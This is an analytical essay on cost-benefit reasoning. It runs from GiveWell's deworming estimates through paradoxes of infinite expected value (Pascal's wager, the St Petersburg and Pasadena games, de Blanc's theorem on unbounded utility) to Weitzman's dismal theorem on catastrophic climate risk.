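Cohen explains the second step in *GiveWell's updated estimate of deworming and decay*. The Busia surveys together suggest that deworming raised incomes by about 11%. GiveWell would have expected an increase of about 1% based on deworming's effects on health. It gives the trial limited weight and estimates a 1.4% increase over 40 years of working life, which is 13% of the measured effect.

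The Happier Lives Institute's *Deworming and decay* objected that the measured effect shrank from one survey to the next, and that fully accounting for this decline would cut the economic benefit by 60%. GiveWell cut the benefit by 10%. It gave the decline only half the weight because the surveys were noisy and had measured income in different ways, and it started by assuming no decay. Cohen describes the weighting as highly subjective.

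Even after these discounts, the result depends heavily on the treatment's low price. Dividing the $80 annual gain by 100 leaves $0.80. If deworming does not lengthen schooling, a gain of about $0.70 a year would repay the treatment with a 10% return. The programme therefore just about breaks even, but it would not at twice the price. The essay is right that deworming needs a low cost to rank well, and deworming does meet that condition.

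GiveWell removed four deworming programmes from its list of top charities in August 2022, the month the essay appeared, as Devex's *GiveWell drops four deworming programs* reported. It did so because it was uncertain about the benefit. By 2025 it no longer considered deworming a high priority. That May it recommended $1.4 million for programmes in Nigeria, Kenya and Pakistan, and it intended the money for Kenya and Pakistan to be its last. GiveWell's *February 2026 Updates* (2026) puts its total grants over the surrounding 12 months at $418 million, so deworming's share was about 0.3%.

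In Kenya, the deworming programme's success weakened the case for funding it further. The share of children with intestinal worms fell from 32% in 2012 to 6% in 2021–22, but GiveWell assumes in its model that infections would return to their original level without its funding. GiveWell says this probably overstates the benefit, because nobody knows how far infections would rebound. GiveWell had earlier estimated that the Kenyan programme was 38.3 times as cost-effective as giving people cash. If infections stayed at their new level without treatment, and the benefit fell in proportion, that figure would be about 7.

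### Changing the cost and the benefit

GiveWell funds programmes that it thinks are at least ten times as cost-effective as cash. It estimates that deworming is 11 to 15 times as cost-effective as cash in most of the Nigerian states it supports, so this section uses 13 as a starting point.

If treatment crowds out lessons, the lost teaching time adds to its cost. Hamory and colleagues' figures imply that teachers cost about $268 per pupil per year, which is $1.34 a day or $0.22 an hour if the school year has 200 six-hour days. A lost hour would therefore add 27% to the $0.83 treatment cost, and a lost day would add 161%. These percentages give only a rough sense of scale for Nigeria.

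| Change | Cost-effectiveness, as a multiple of cash |
|---|---|
| None | 13 |
| Double the cost | 6.5 |
| Add an hour of lost lessons | 10.2 |
| Add a day of lost lessons | 5.0 |
| Halve the benefit | 6.5 |
| Double the cost and halve the benefit | 3.3 |
| Take the Kenyan earnings result at face value | About 100 |

Doubling the cost lowers the ratio of benefit to cost as much as halving the benefit does, so the number that could be further off matters more. GiveWell's full cost estimates for the programmes above range from $0.66 to $1.03. Its two discounts together divide the benefit by about 100, and a missed cost could reduce the ratio as much only if deworming a child in Kenya really cost about $66. The ranking therefore depends much more on the benefit estimate.

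Small costs can still change a funding decision when a programme is close to the threshold. A 30% increase in cost, only $0.20 per child at the Kenyan price, would lower an estimate of 13 to the threshold of 10. GiveWell's estimate for its Pakistani programme was exactly 10, so any omitted cost would put it below the threshold.

A comparison with school meals is less sensitive to the cost estimate. Croke and colleagues estimate that $1,000 spent on deworming adds a total of 145 kg to children's weight where at least 20% of children have worms, while $1,000 spent on school feeding adds 6.2 kg. They use an Indian cost of $0.34 per treatment, including teachers' time. At GiveWell's African figure of $0.77, deworming adds 64 kg, still about ten times as much as school feeding. Both programmes have other benefits, so this comparison covers only part of their value.

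### Why a cheap programme can go unused

The essay also argues that no beneficial option is truly costless, because if one were, someone would already have taken it. This assumes that the people who could act know about the benefit, have a reason to care about it and can organise the work.

None of these is guaranteed with deworming. The evidence on earnings took two decades to collect. Part of the health benefit goes to neighbours, and any extra income arrives long after the official who approved the programme has left the job. In 2001 the charity in Busia asked parents in a randomly chosen half of the early-treatment schools to share the cost, and the proportion of children taking the pills fell from 75% to 18%. The parents may have doubted that the pills worked, but they also had no reason to pay to protect other people's children.

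Organisational problems can hinder deworming in India. GiveWell's *Lookback* (2025) reviews about $10 million of grants that paid Evidence Action to help state governments run a national deworming day. The health department buys the pills and the education department hands them out, and officials said that the two departments would not hold their planning meetings without Evidence Action. One state official was responsible for 20 health programmes. Evidence Action's staff also reminded officials when drug contracts were about to expire.

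In five states, the share of children treated rose from about 55% to about 80% in the three years after this help began. GiveWell cannot tell how much of the rise would have happened anyway. It estimates that the grants were 8 times as cost-effective as cash, with a plausible range from 2 to 16. The estimate would be about 25 times if it credited Evidence Action with the whole increase. GiveWell is also unsure why the officials could not have done these jobs themselves. The officials praised Evidence Action's staff, but they did so with the staff in the room.

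Officials' attention is scarce, so a programme that relies on it is not free. But Evidence Action's budget goes largely towards supplying that attention, and the programme's estimated cost already includes that budget. Rumours can also stop a cheap programme. In 2018 several schools in the Nigerian state of Oyo cancelled their deworming day after false reports that the pills had killed children.

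If people don't use an option, that is a reason to check whether it has hidden costs or a smaller benefit than advertised, but it does not show that either is true.

### What a minimum cost would do

A funder who distrusts very low costs might count every programme as costing at least $1 per child. Suppose one programme really costs $0.50 per child and yields 5 units of benefit, while another costs $5 and yields 40. The first produces 10 units per dollar and the second produces 8. The $1 minimum lowers the first programme's calculated ratio to 5, so the funder chooses the second. With $1 million to spend, that choice yields 8 million units instead of 10 million.

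A floor also removes the reward for cutting costs below it. With a minimum of $1 per child, a programme that costs $0.90 per child scores the same as an equally good one that costs $0.20. The effect of a floor depends on its unit too. A minimum of $1 per child doubles the recorded cost of the $0.50 programme, but a minimum of $100 per school does not change it in a school of 400 pupils, where treatment costs $200.

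An evaluator who suspects a missing cost can estimate it and add it wherever it applies. If deworming takes an hour of lessons, the evaluator should add $0.22 per child to its cost and to the cost of any other programme that takes an hour of the same lessons. If a programme uses no school time, its ratio does not change, however cheap it is.

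## Infinite expected values

A fuller count of costs can correct the ratio for deworming because the benefit is finite. If the expected benefit is infinite, the ratio is infinite at any finite cost. The expected benefit can be infinite because one possible outcome is infinitely good, or because the outcomes are all finite but their benefits grow too fast for their falling probabilities to offset.

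### Pascal's wager and infinite outcomes

The best-known infinite outcome is the heaven in Pascal's wager, an argument by the 17th-century mathematician Blaise Pascal. Hájek (2003), in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, sets it out as a table of utilities:

| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | Infinite | Finite |
| Wager against God | Finite | Finite |

Wagering for God means taking up a way of life that fosters belief. If the probability p that God exists is above zero, wagering for God has an infinite expected utility (p × ∞ plus a finite term), while wagering against God has a finite one. Pascal concludes that a rational person should wager for God, however small p is.

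Hájek accepts these premises for the sake of argument and shows that the conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose someone tosses a coin and wagers for God only if it lands heads. Half of infinity is still infinity, so this plan has the same expected utility as wagering for God outright. The same is true of wagering for God only if a lottery ticket wins. Even someone who ignores the question and goes for a beer has some chance of ending up a believer, so going for a beer also has infinite expected utility, as does every other action.

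*Mixed Strategies Can't Evade Pascal's Wager* defends Pascal against this objection. One possible defence is that a person whose coin lands tails faces the same choice again, so has the same reason to toss again. Anyone who keeps tossing will almost certainly end up wagering for God. But tossing again and going for a beer both have infinite expected utility, so maximising it gives no reason to keep tossing.

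Hájek also discusses a tie-breaker from the philosopher George Schlesinger, which is to choose the option with the highest probability of the infinite prize. Hájek finds this plausible at first sight, but it is an extra principle that Pascal never used.

The tie also matters for charity. Suppose a donor thinks a research programme has a tiny chance of an infinitely good result. If the donor buys lunch instead, the programme might still succeed with someone else's money. Buying lunch therefore also has an infinite expected benefit, so the rule gives no reason to donate anything, let alone the unlimited sums that *Keeping it Real* warns about.

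### Finite prizes with an infinite expectation

In the St Petersburg gamble, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins $2^n if that takes n tosses. Every prize is finite, and the player has a three-in-four chance of winning $4 or less, but the expected value is infinite. Each possible prize adds $1 to the expected value, so a shortened game that pays nothing if the first n tosses are all tails has an expected value of $n. The full gamble always pays at least as much as the shortened one, and sometimes more, so its expected value is greater than $n. This is true for every n, so the expected value can't be finite.

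The expected value is finite if the player is certain that the bank can't pay the larger prizes. With a limit of 2^30 dollars, about $1.07 billion, it is only $31, because each of the first 30 prizes contributes $1 and all the longer runs together contribute another $1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* reports a reply by Hájek and Michael Smithson to the objection that nobody could pay the larger prizes. If the player gives any positive probability to the bank being able to pay in full, the expectation is infinite again, even if the player is 99.9999% sure of the billion-dollar limit. The prizes could also be something other than money, such as days in heaven.

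The St Petersburg gamble, the Petrograd game (which adds $1 to every prize) and a 50% chance of playing the St Petersburg gamble all have infinite expected value, so they tie. If each game stops after n tosses, the ties disappear. The St Petersburg gamble then has an expected value of n, Petrograd has n + 1 (with the extra $1 paid in any case) and the 50% chance has n/2.

The encyclopedia also describes a version with a biased coin that lands heads only 40% of the time, which makes long runs of tails more common. If the game stops after 30 tosses, this version has an expected value of about 945, compared with 30 for the fair coin. Without that limit, both games have infinite expected value, so expected value ranks them equally.

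Hájek's objection to Pascal therefore applies without any infinite outcome. Staying in bed has an infinite expected value if it leaves some chance of one day playing the St Petersburg gamble. Schlesinger's tie-breaker no longer helps in general, because there may be no infinite prize whose probability a person could maximise. The gamble and the gamble plus $1, for example, are both certain to pay a finite prize.

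### Why infinite costs do not restore the ratio

Infinity divided by infinity is undefined because the ratio depends on how the two quantities grow. Suppose a project's benefit is one St Petersburg gamble and its cost is another, with a separate coin. If both games stop after at most n tosses, each has an expected value of n, so the ratio of benefit to cost is 1. If the cost game can run for up to 2n tosses instead, the ratio is one half. If it can run for up to n² tosses, the ratio is 1/n, which approaches zero as n grows.

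In all three cases both games approach the full gamble, so nothing in the project itself favours one answer over the others.

Averaging the ratio of benefit to cost doesn't help. If the coins are independent, the average ratio is the average benefit times the average of 1 divided by the cost. The second average is 1/3, but the first is infinite, so the average ratio is infinite too.

The formula can fail even when the right answer is obvious. Suppose the project's cost is exactly half its benefit however the coin falls. The benefit-cost ratio is then 2 in every outcome. But the expected benefit and the expected cost are both infinite, so their ratio is undefined.

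### The Pasadena game and the order of addition

An expected value can also depend on the order in which someone adds its terms. *Vexing Expectations* (Nover and Hájek, 2004) demonstrates this with the Pasadena game. The player tosses a coin until it lands heads. If that happens on toss n, the player wins 2^n/n units of utility if n is odd and loses that amount if n is even. The first four possible results are a gain of 2, a loss of 2, a gain of about 2.7 and a loss of 4.

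Multiplying each result by its probability gives

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − 1/6 + …

which approaches the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. Now take the same terms in a different order, with two losses after each gain:

1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + 1/5 − 1/10 − 1/12 + …

Combining each gain with the loss directly after it turns this into 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/6 − 1/8 + 1/10 − 1/12 + …, in which every term is half the corresponding term in the first series. The total is therefore about 0.35, although both series contain every gain and loss exactly once.

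Adding the terms in a different order can produce any total, because the gains alone add up to infinity and so do the losses. We can reach 100 by adding gains until the total passes 100, then losses until it drops below 100, and repeating. The terms shrink towards zero, so the total approaches 100. The same method can reach −100, and other orders make the total grow without limit in either direction.

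The right order may be the order of the tosses. *Putting Expectations in Order* (2022) argues that decision theory is rightly sensitive to order, and that its real problem with the Pasadena game is that it gives several conflicting answers. Nover and Hájek reject any privileged order. They imagine writing each payoff on a card, dropping the cards and picking them up in a different order. They argue that the game hasn't changed, so its value shouldn't either.

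Their case is stronger in a version without a coin. The encyclopedia describes generating the results of the St Petersburg gamble by throwing a dart at a line. Landing in the first half counts as heads on the first toss, landing in the next quarter counts as heads on the second, and so on. If a dart decides the Pasadena game this way, there is no sequence of tosses to follow.

Expected-value comparisons can fail even when the choice is easy. The Altadena game pays one unit more than the Pasadena game in every case, so it is clearly better, but neither game has an expected value. An option with even a small chance of leading to one of these games also has no expected value.

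### Menger's argument against logarithmic utility

Daniel Bernoulli solved the St Petersburg gamble by measuring utility as the logarithm of wealth. For a player whose only wealth is the prize, the gamble is then worth the same as receiving $4 for certain.

In 1934 the mathematician Karl Menger showed that this works only for prizes that don't grow too fast. *The time resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox* (Peters, 2010) gives Menger's version, in which the first heads on toss n multiplies the player's wealth by e to the power 2^n, where e is about 2.718. A player who starts with $10,000 would have about $74,000 if the first heads came on toss one, $546,000 on toss two and $30 million on toss three. The logarithm of wealth rises by 2^n with probability 1/2^n, so the expected gain in utility is 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which diverges as the expected dollars did before.

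The same method works against any utility function with no upper limit, because for each n the designer of the game can choose a prize with a utility of at least 2^n. Only a bounded utility function rules out every such game.

Peters disputes Menger's conclusion that no normal person would stake a fortune on the game. The smallest prize is 6.4 times the player's wealth, so anyone who pays less than their whole fortune for a ticket is sure to come out ahead.

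Peters is right about that example, but it is easy to repair. Suppose the game pays nothing unless the first ten tosses are all tails, a 1 in 1,024 chance, and after that it pays Menger's prizes. Losing 99% of one's wealth lowers its logarithm by only 4.6, while the expected gain in utility is still infinite. A person with logarithmic utility should therefore pay 99% of their wealth for a ticket that will almost certainly win nothing.

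Peters would replace utility with the long-run growth rate of a player's wealth. This gives the same formula as expected logarithmic utility, but Peters justifies it differently, by arguing that a player who can repeat the game will eventually recover any losses. Peters acknowledges that this requires the chance to play equivalent games as often as one likes. A person who plays only once may never recover the loss.

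### The case of Lin

*Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs, 2020) argues that avoiding infinite numbers and comparing the St Petersburg gamble directly with other options still leads to bad choices. Its example is Lin, who values every dollar equally and chooses by expected value when there are finitely many possible outcomes. She also prefers one option to another if it is sure to be at least as good and might be better.

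Lin values the gamble at more than $n for every n, because it is better than each of the shortened games. So it is worth more to her than any prize it could pay. But she would not give up something worth more than every finite sum, such as true love (Russell and Isaacs's suggestion), in order to play, since the gamble is sure to pay only a finite amount. No outcome is worth exactly as much as the gamble, so it has no fair price. Adding infinite values to her utility scale would not give it one, because getting an outcome with any of those values for certain would be better than playing.

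Now suppose Lin has a ticket for one St Petersburg gamble, A. A stranger offers to exchange it for a ticket to B, an identical gamble on a different coin, and to add $100. The round trip to make the exchange costs $50. Lin knows neither result, so B plus a net $50 looks better than A, and she sets out.

On the stranger's doorstep, she learns that B's coin first landed heads on the fourth toss, so B is worth $16. The exchange would now give her $116. She still doesn't know A's result, and A is worth more to her than any finite sum, so she keeps it and goes home $50 poorer.

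Lin would have refused even if B had paid a billion dollars, because that is also finite. She could have known before leaving that she would refuse, and if she had stayed home, she would have had the same ticket and $50 more.

Looking ahead would prevent this mistake but lead to another. Suppose the stranger is coming to Lin instead. He will tell her A's result, then offer her B in exchange for A and $100. She foresees that she will accept, because A will then have a known finite value and B won't. For now, though, she prefers A minus $50 to B minus $100. She therefore pays $50 to avoid the meeting, when she could have met him, refused the exchange and kept both the ticket and the money.

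A funder with two projects of this kind would have a similar problem. Whichever it evaluated first would turn out to have a finite benefit, so the funder would prefer the other, however large that benefit was.

### The Countable Sure Thing Principle

Russell and Isaacs trace Lin's mistakes to her violation of what they call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. The principle applies to a list of cases, possibly infinite, exactly one of which will occur and each of which has a positive probability. If option B is at least as good as option A given each case, then B is at least as good overall. If B is also strictly better given at least one case, then it is strictly better overall.

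Lin prefers B given any particular result of A's coin, and prefers A given any particular result of B's coin. The principle would therefore require her to prefer each ticket to the other, which is impossible.

When the list is finite, this is in effect the Sure Thing Principle of the statistician Leonard Savage, a central part of standard decision theory. For example, if someone would rather take the train than drive whether or not it rains, they should prefer the train without waiting for the forecast. One argument for the principle is that people who violate it can end up with a plan that is sure to be worse than another they could have followed, and may pay to avoid information. Russell and Isaacs argue that both points apply equally to infinite lists.

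They borrow a further argument from the philosopher Frank Arntzenius. In it, a friend shares all of Lin's beliefs and values and has also seen B's result, but may only advise her what to do. The friend would advise her to keep A whatever the result. Yet before she learns the result, Lin would rather commit to the exchange than follow this advice, even though the friend knows more than she does.

Lin would avoid this problem with a bounded utility function, although Russell and Isaacs show that some preferences involving infinite values also satisfy the principle.

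### McGee's Dutch book

A Dutch book is a set of bets that each look favourable but together guarantee a loss. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) discusses one that the philosopher Vann McGee devised against people with unbounded utility. Someone will toss a coin until it lands tails, and offers an endless list of bets on how many tosses that will take. The first four bets are as follows.

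| Bet | Gain | Loss | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3 if tails first comes on toss 1 | $1 if tails never comes | $1.50 |
| 2 | $9 if tails first comes on toss 2 | $4 if it comes on toss 1 | $0.25 |
| 3 | $21 if tails first comes on toss 3 | $10 if it comes on toss 2 | $0.125 |
| 4 | $45 if tails first comes on toss 4 | $22 if it comes on toss 3 | $0.0625 |

The chance that tails never comes is zero, so every bet has a positive expected value, and these values add up to $2. But a person who accepts all the bets always loses $1. If tails first comes on toss 2, for instance, they gain $9 on the second bet and lose $10 on the third.

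Arntzenius and colleagues deny that this makes unbounded utility irrational. If the person must decide on all the bets at once, they are choosing among combinations of bets, and accepting every bet is a bad combination even though each bet looks good by itself.

They illustrate this with a story about Eve, whom Satan offers an apple cut into infinitely many pieces. She can take any finite number without penalty, but God will expel her from Eden if she takes infinitely many. Whatever else she takes, one more piece gives her more apple and never causes the expulsion. But if she takes every piece for this reason, God expels her. She should take some large finite number, although no finite number is best.

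McGee's bets have the same structure. Someone who accepts only the first k bets has an expected gain of 2 − 1/2^k dollars, which rises with each added bet. With 20 bets, they have about a one-in-a-million chance of winning $3.1 million and will almost certainly lose $1. Accepting all the bets guarantees the $1 loss.

If the bets come one at a time, the person should commit in advance to stopping at some point. Arntzenius and colleagues accept that someone who can't make a binding commitment may lose money, but they don't consider that person irrational.

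They support this with a game with two tickets, A and B, whose values are powers of two and have infinite expectations. Whatever a player learns about the value of one ticket, the other has a higher expected value. If A is worth $4, for example, B has a 3/7 chance of being worth $8 and a 4/7 chance of being worth $2, so its expected value is about $4.57.

In the first round, the player learns A's value and may pay one cent to receive B minus A. The player then forgets A's value, learns B's and may pay another cent to receive A minus B. Paying looks worthwhile each time, but the two exchanges cancel out and the player loses two cents. Arntzenius and colleagues find no fault in the player's reasoning in either round. The player loses money because they could not control what they would do later.

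Russell and Isaacs reply that neither defence rescues Lin in a way specific to infinite cases. Eve's poor choice is excusable because every choice available to her is worse than some other one. But staying at home was sure to leave Lin $50 better off than she ended up, and no other plan was sure to beat staying at home.

The appeal to binding does apply to Lin, who would have been willing to commit to the exchange in advance. But the appeal doesn't depend on infinity. If being unable to make commitments excuses a sure loss, it also excuses people who violate Savage's finite principle, so the usual argument against them fails too.

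This is a good answer to anyone who accepts Savage's principle because it prevents sure losses, but people who reject that argument, or accept the principle for other reasons, need not be persuaded. Russell and Isaacs are not certain themselves. They discuss Arntzenius and colleagues' example of Methuselah, who would give up a guaranteed dollar for any chance, however small, of a long enough extension to his life. His preferences seem reasonable, but they require unbounded utility, which would give him the same problem as Lin.

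### De Blanc's theorem

An agent that keeps an open mind about how the world works may face divergent expectations in every decision, even though nobody is likely to offer it the St Petersburg gamble. De Blanc proved this in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) for a simple model in which an agent chooses a number and an unknown environment returns another. In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009), De Blanc extended the proof to an agent that acts repeatedly and observes the results.

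The later theorem makes three main assumptions:

- The agent gives a positive probability to every computable environment, meaning every way the world might respond that a computer program could reproduce. A program must also be able to calculate a positive lower limit for each of these probabilities.
- Utility depends only on what the agent perceives.
- Utility is computably unbounded from above. This means that a program can find initial stretches of experience that guarantee a utility above any chosen number.

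The proof uses the fact that a short program can produce an enormous number. Suppose a program of 30 characters prints 10 to the power 10^100, and each character divides the program's probability by 100. The probability is then 10^−60, which is far from small enough to offset a utility that large.

To generalize this, de Blanc lists all programs in order and defines B(n) as the largest number that any of the first n programs outputs before stopping. B(n) exceeds every computable function infinitely often, so no program can calculate an upper bound for it.

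De Blanc then turns the programs that produce these record numbers into possible environments. Each environment matches everything the agent has seen so far, then provides experiences whose utility is at least the number the program produces. The third assumption guarantees that a computer search can find such experiences.

By the first assumption, each environment's probability has a computable lower bound. The reciprocal of that bound is also computable, so B(n) exceeds it infinitely often. Each time it does, the environment's utility times its probability is at least 1. The expected utility therefore has infinitely many terms of at least 1, so the sum cannot converge to a finite number.

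The expected utility of every plan the agent could follow is either infinite or undefined. If utility is also computably unbounded from below, the expected utility is always undefined. More evidence doesn't help, because de Blanc can construct environments that cause this problem and fit any finite set of observations.

The second assumption limits what the theorem implies for charity, because a funder usually cares about what happens to other people and not only about its own perceptions. De Blanc calls the assumption philosophically questionable but thinks the argument might extend to some other kinds of utility function.

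Another solution is to exclude some computable environments. But if the agent gives an environment zero probability, no observation can raise that probability through ordinary updating. De Blanc also gives an example of an unbounded utility function that no program can compute but whose expectation is always finite. He suggests that the simplest solution may be a bounded utility function.

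## Losses without a lower limit: the dismal theorem

When losses grow like the prizes in the St Petersburg gamble, the expected value can be minus infinity. The best-known argument of this kind concerns climate change, the third example in *Keeping it Real*. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman showed that a standard method for valuing climate policy can give an infinite answer, a result he called the dismal theorem.

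### From limited data to a fat tail

Climate sensitivity is the eventual rise in average temperature if carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubles. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change put it at 2 to 4.5 °C, but could not exclude much higher values. (Its 2021 report narrowed the likely range to 2.5 to 4 °C.) Weitzman pooled the 22 studies behind the 2007 figure and got roughly a 5% chance of more than 7 °C and a 1% chance of more than 10 °C. When he allowed for feedbacks such as methane from thawing permafrost, the 5% and 1% thresholds rose to about 10 °C and 20 °C. He called the results "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

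The theorem doesn't depend on these numbers. It starts from the fact that nobody knows how widely the possible outcomes are spread. Suppose the logarithm of future consumption follows a normal distribution, but analysts have to estimate its width from a few observations. They must allow for the chance that the true width is larger than their estimate. Averaging over the possible widths gives a Student-t distribution, which looks like a normal distribution but has fat tails.

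With ten observations, a result has about a 1 in 2,700 chance of falling below the average by more than five times the estimated spread. For a normal distribution whose spread is known, the chance is about 1 in 3.5 million. More data makes the tail thinner, but Weitzman shows that it stays fat after any finite number of observations. He shows that this also holds for many other starting distributions.

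### CRRA utility has no floor or no ceiling

The next step concerns how bad very low consumption is. Economists usually measure this with constant relative risk aversion (CRRA) utility:

U(C) = C^(1 − η) / (1 − η)

Here C is consumption and η (eta) sets how fast extra consumption loses value. When η is exactly 1, the formula becomes the logarithm of C.

| Value of η | Utility as consumption approaches zero | Utility as consumption grows without limit |
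|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and 1 | Approaches 0 | Rises without limit |
| Exactly 1 | Falls without limit | Rises without limit |
| Above 1 | Falls without limit | Approaches 0 from below |

No value of η bounds utility both above and below. Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, puts the usual range of η at 1.5 to 4, where utility has an upper bound but no lower bound.

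Marginal utility, the value of a little extra consumption, is C^−η. If η is 2, marginal utility is 100 times today's level when consumption falls to a tenth, and 10,000 times when consumption falls to a hundredth. It grows without limit as consumption approaches zero for every positive η, including values below 1, where utility has a floor. A floor under utility therefore does not cap marginal utility, but it can keep expected utility finite. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, cites a proof by Kenneth Arrow that a utility function with a floor and diminishing marginal utility gives a finite expected utility whenever expected consumption is finite.

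### Making the worst case worse

Suppose η is 2, so utility is −1/C, and today's consumption is 1. Future consumption will almost certainly be 1 as well, but there is a small chance of a collapse. The table adds worse and worse collapses, each a tenth as likely as the one before.

| Consumption after collapse | Probability | Added expected loss of utility | Added expected marginal utility |
|---|---|---|---|
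| 10% of today's | 1 in 1,000 | 0.009 | 0.1 |
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0099 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00999 | 10 |
| 0.01% | 1 in 1 million | 0.009999 | 100 |

Each row adds about 0.01 to the expected loss, so an endless list makes the loss infinite. Expected marginal utility diverges much faster, because each row adds ten times as much as the last. If each collapse were instead a thousandth as likely as the one before, the rows would add 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on to expected marginal utility, for a total of about 0.11.

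Weitzman's theorem is about the last column. He calculates how much consumption society should give up today for one extra unit that is certain to arrive in the future. This amount is expected future marginal utility divided by today's marginal utility, times a discount factor. In his model, the probability of collapse falls even more slowly than in the table, so the amount is infinite for every positive η, even after discounting.

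### What happens to cost-benefit analysis

A policy that could remove every row of an endless table would be worth almost any sacrifice. Even living on 0.01% of today's consumption has a utility of −10,000, which is better than an expected utility of minus infinity.

Expected utility cannot rank policies that only reduce the risk. Suppose one policy halves every probability in the table and another cuts every probability by 90%, for the same price. The second is plainly better, but both leave an expected utility of minus infinity, and so does doing nothing. If the table stops after a fixed number of rows, the second policy has the higher expected utility, but how much to pay for it depends on where the table stops.

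In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), William Nordhaus, who developed the DICE model of climate and the economy, considers an asteroid that would reduce consumption to zero and would cost $10 trillion to deflect. With CRRA utility and η above 1, the world should pay even if the chance of a collision is 1 in 10 to the power of a million.

In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), Weitzman treats the infinity as a sign that the result of a cost-benefit analysis can depend almost entirely on how it handles extreme outcomes. He doesn't recommend spending everything on the climate, and he accepts that nobody would do so.

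### An infinite price for the first unit

An infinite value for one extra unit does not by itself justify unlimited spending, as Horowitz and Lange (2014) point out in *Cost–benefit analysis under uncertainty*. The value is infinite only for the first tiny amount set aside, and it falls as society sets aside more.

Suppose future consumption has a 99% chance of being 1 and a 1% chance of being zero, and people can store some of today's consumption safely. With η at 2 and no discounting, storing nothing gives an expected utility of minus infinity, so storing even a tiny amount is infinitely valuable. But once people have stored something, they can no longer end up with nothing, and the best amount to store is finite, at about 13% of today's consumption. If the 1% risk were instead 1 in 10,000, the best amount would fall to about 3%.

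Millner accepts this argument but questions whether anyone can store consumption safely against climate change. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries, so some chance of catastrophe may remain whatever governments do. A policy that cuts the chance of zero consumption from 1% to 0.5% still leaves expected utility at minus infinity.

He gives a condition for when this happens. Suppose that at very high temperatures T, consumption falls in proportion to T^−γ, and the probability density of T falls in proportion to T^−g. Expected utility is then finite only if

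g > 1 + γ(η − 1)

DICE uses a γ of 2, and one simple climate model gives a g of 2, so η has to be below 1.5 for expected utility to be finite. With a steeper damage estimate by Weitzman, where γ is about 6.7, the limit falls to 1.15. If a policy raises g enough to meet this condition, governments have a reason to adopt at least that much. If no policy can, every policy has an expected utility of minus infinity, so expected utility can't rank them. Millner thinks we can't rule this out with current knowledge, which is a weaker claim than saying it is likely.

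### Nordhaus on fat tails and risk aversion

In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), Nordhaus concluded that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. His 2010 paper shows that the tail has to be fat enough for the level of risk aversion, η. If the probability density of very low consumption, C, falls in proportion to C^k, expected marginal utility is infinite only when η is at least k + 1, so it stays finite even with a fat tail if η is lower than that.

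To see how fat the tail might be, Nordhaus examined output per person in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Falls of at least 15% within ten years were common, and in about 1% of his observations output fell by more than half. He took the tail exponent to be about 3 and concluded that the theorem would apply only if η were at least 4, which is higher than economists usually find.

This is less reassuring than it looks. Judging by his graph, the exponent Nordhaus estimated describes the cumulative probability, and so is one higher than k. With an exponent of 3, the dismal theorem would then require an η of only 3. For falls of more than 70%, his estimate was 2.36, which is well within the usual range for η. But it is imprecise, and the most extreme observations all come from Liberia. National disasters are also an uncertain guide to a global one, since a ruined country can still receive aid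 and trade with others.

Weitzman agrees that the theorem needs a combination of conditions, but disagrees with Nordhaus about who bears the burden of proof. He argues that Nordhaus uses CRRA utility in his own models, so if its behaviour at low consumption is unbelievable, Nordhaus's results are also in doubt. Weitzman adds that a policymaker who gives each side a 50% chance of being right should lean towards the fat-tailed advice, because ignoring it could have much worse consequences. This is sensible when the losses are finite, but if they are infinite, the same argument applies to a policymaker who gives Weitzman a one-in-a-billion chance of being right, which makes it much less persuasive.

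### Do physical limits remove the problem?

One way to avoid the theorem's conclusion is to deny that the tail is fat. Weitzman's result depends on what analysts assume before they see any data. Millner notes that another standard way of representing ignorance, the principle of maximum entropy, leads to a thin tail.

Another way is to put an upper bound on temperature. Nordhaus used 400,000 years of Antarctic ice-core data to argue that climate sensitivity cannot be much above 12 °C. The speed of warming is also limited, because higher sensitivities take longer to have their full effect. In a simple model that Millner describes, warming by any given date is bounded even if climate sensitivity is not.

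But limiting temperature does not necessarily limit losses. In Millner's model, the upper limit on temperature rises in proportion to the square root of time. If consumption would reach zero at some temperature, the limit will eventually exceed that temperature. Any positive probability of zero consumption then makes expected utility minus infinity if η is 1 or more. Many climate models avoid this only because their damage formulas never let consumption reach zero, even at temperatures that Millner notes would boil blood.

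Nobody has data on the damage from extreme warming, so economists extrapolate from small temperature changes. In DICE, consumption falls by 19% at 10 °C of warming, while in a formula that Pindyck uses for illustration it falls by 91%. Weitzman compares DICE's type of formula, 1/(1 + aT²), with an exponential one, e^(−bT²). If both give a 2% loss at 2.5 °C, the first leaves 75% of consumption at 10 °C and the second leaves 72%, but at 30 °C they leave 25% and 5%. Economists could hardly distinguish the two formulas using observations of mild warming.

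### Pindyck's cap on marginal utility

Pindyck objects that marginal utility should not become infinite. Zero consumption usually means death, so an extra unit is worth a great deal at that point, but still a finite amount. If marginal utility stops rising below some level of consumption, its expected value is finite however fat the tail is.

He tests this with two distributions of warming, each with about a 10% chance of exceeding 4.5 °C. The chance of exceeding 10 °C is 0.7% in the thin-tailed distribution and 4% in the fat-tailed one. Consumption is 1/(1 + T) and η is 2. His formulas give the following values for expected marginal utility, which is 1 without warming.

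| Consumption at which marginal utility stops rising | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of today's | 9.2 | 6.8 |
| 10% | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| 1% | 13.0 | 63 |
| 0.1% | 13.0 | 298 |
| No cap | 13.0 | Infinite |

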